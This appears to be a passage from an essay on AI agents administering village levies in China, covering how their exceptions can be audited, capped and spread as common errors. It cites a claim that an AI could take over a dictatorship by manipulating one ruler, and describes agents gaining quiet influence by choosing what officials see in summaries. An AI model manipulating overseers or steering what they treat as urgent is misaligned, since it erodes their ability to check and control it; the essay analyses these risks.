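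The rule engine still needs someone to shut off the water. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because an autocrat's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. A sluice gate operator who lives in the village may falsely report that the gate is stuck. Some human discretion would therefore survive until the county installed a gate it could close remotely.

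### Why exceptions are hard to check

If an agent only applies a rule, an inspector can check its work by running the rule again on the same data. If the results differ, the agent made a mistake. This check doesn't work for exceptions, because the agent is meant to depart from the rule, and the inspector has to judge whether it had a good reason.

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the choice between giving an algorithm wide latitude and having people check its decisions an "autonomy trade-off". Checking every exception would create a backlog and might not catch many errors, since an approver in the county town sees only the agent's account of the flood. To find out whether the fields were under water, the approver would have to send someone or ask a resident, as the cadre used to do.

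A ruler could check a sample instead. Suppose agents postpone 100,000 payments a year and inspectors visit 2,000 of those households at random, taking half a day for each. The visits would take 1,000 working days, or about a year's work for five inspectors. If 100 of the 2,000 households didn't deserve a postponement, the ruler knows that about 5% of all the postponements were wrong, give or take one percentage point. Local governments would have reason to win over the inspectors, as Chinese cities did with the firms that ran their air monitors, but choosing the visits at random would make that hard.

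The ruler can also limit the damage from a wrong exception. An agent that can postpone a levy but not cancel it only delays the state's revenue, as long as the family eventually pays. A limit of 20,000 yuan per village would cover the 60 riverside families and stop the agent from excusing everyone. Rulers could fairly easily allow such small, reversible and politically harmless exceptions. Few would let software do what the county secretary did in Xiaogang and ignore a central ban.

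Autocrats may also see powerful software as a threat to themselves. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy, because it would have to manipulate only one paranoid person. Letting an agent postpone irrigation fees would give it far less power than a takeover would require.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a slower loss of control. In Tang-dynasty China, emperors used eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past the slow civil service. Over time the messengers gained the authority to put some memorials first and delay others, which let them influence what the emperor treated as urgent, sometimes without falsifying anything. Futian's agents are in a similar position when they turn thousands of complaints into a short list of causes, because the official who reads the list will rarely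 check it against the originals.

Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with greater state capacity and more digital government had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. These countries may have fewer failures or may be better at hiding them, and the comparison does not show which.

### The same mistake everywhere

Shared models can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose 1,000 villages face the same unusual problem, and each village's cadre has a 5% chance of handling it badly. If the cadres decide independently, about 50 villages will suffer. If one model with the same 5% chance of error decides for all of them, there is a 95% chance that no village suffers and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 50 either way, but a ruler can handle 50 separate local quarrels much more easily than 1,000 villages with the same complaint in the same week.

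Officials under the same pressure can make the same mistakes, as when Chinese officials exaggerated harvests during the Great Leap Forward. Replacing many officials with one model therefore does not always replace independent mistakes with a common one. A shared model also works from different local information in each village, so its mistakes may differ between villages.

But people everywhere can learn to exploit a shared model. If a cadre is easily swayed by stories about sick grandmothers, only families in that township will know. If an agent postpones the levy whenever a family mentions contaminated seed, the tip could spread by phone within a few days to every village that uses the same model. The ruler would then have to restrict the agent's power to grant postponements to anyone, including families whose seed really was contaminated.

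Under the Chinese guidelines, provinces can run their own models, so a mistake in one province's model would affect only counties in that province, about 90 on average. That protects the centre only if the provinces choose different models, but in early 2025, cities in several parts of the country chose DeepSeek.
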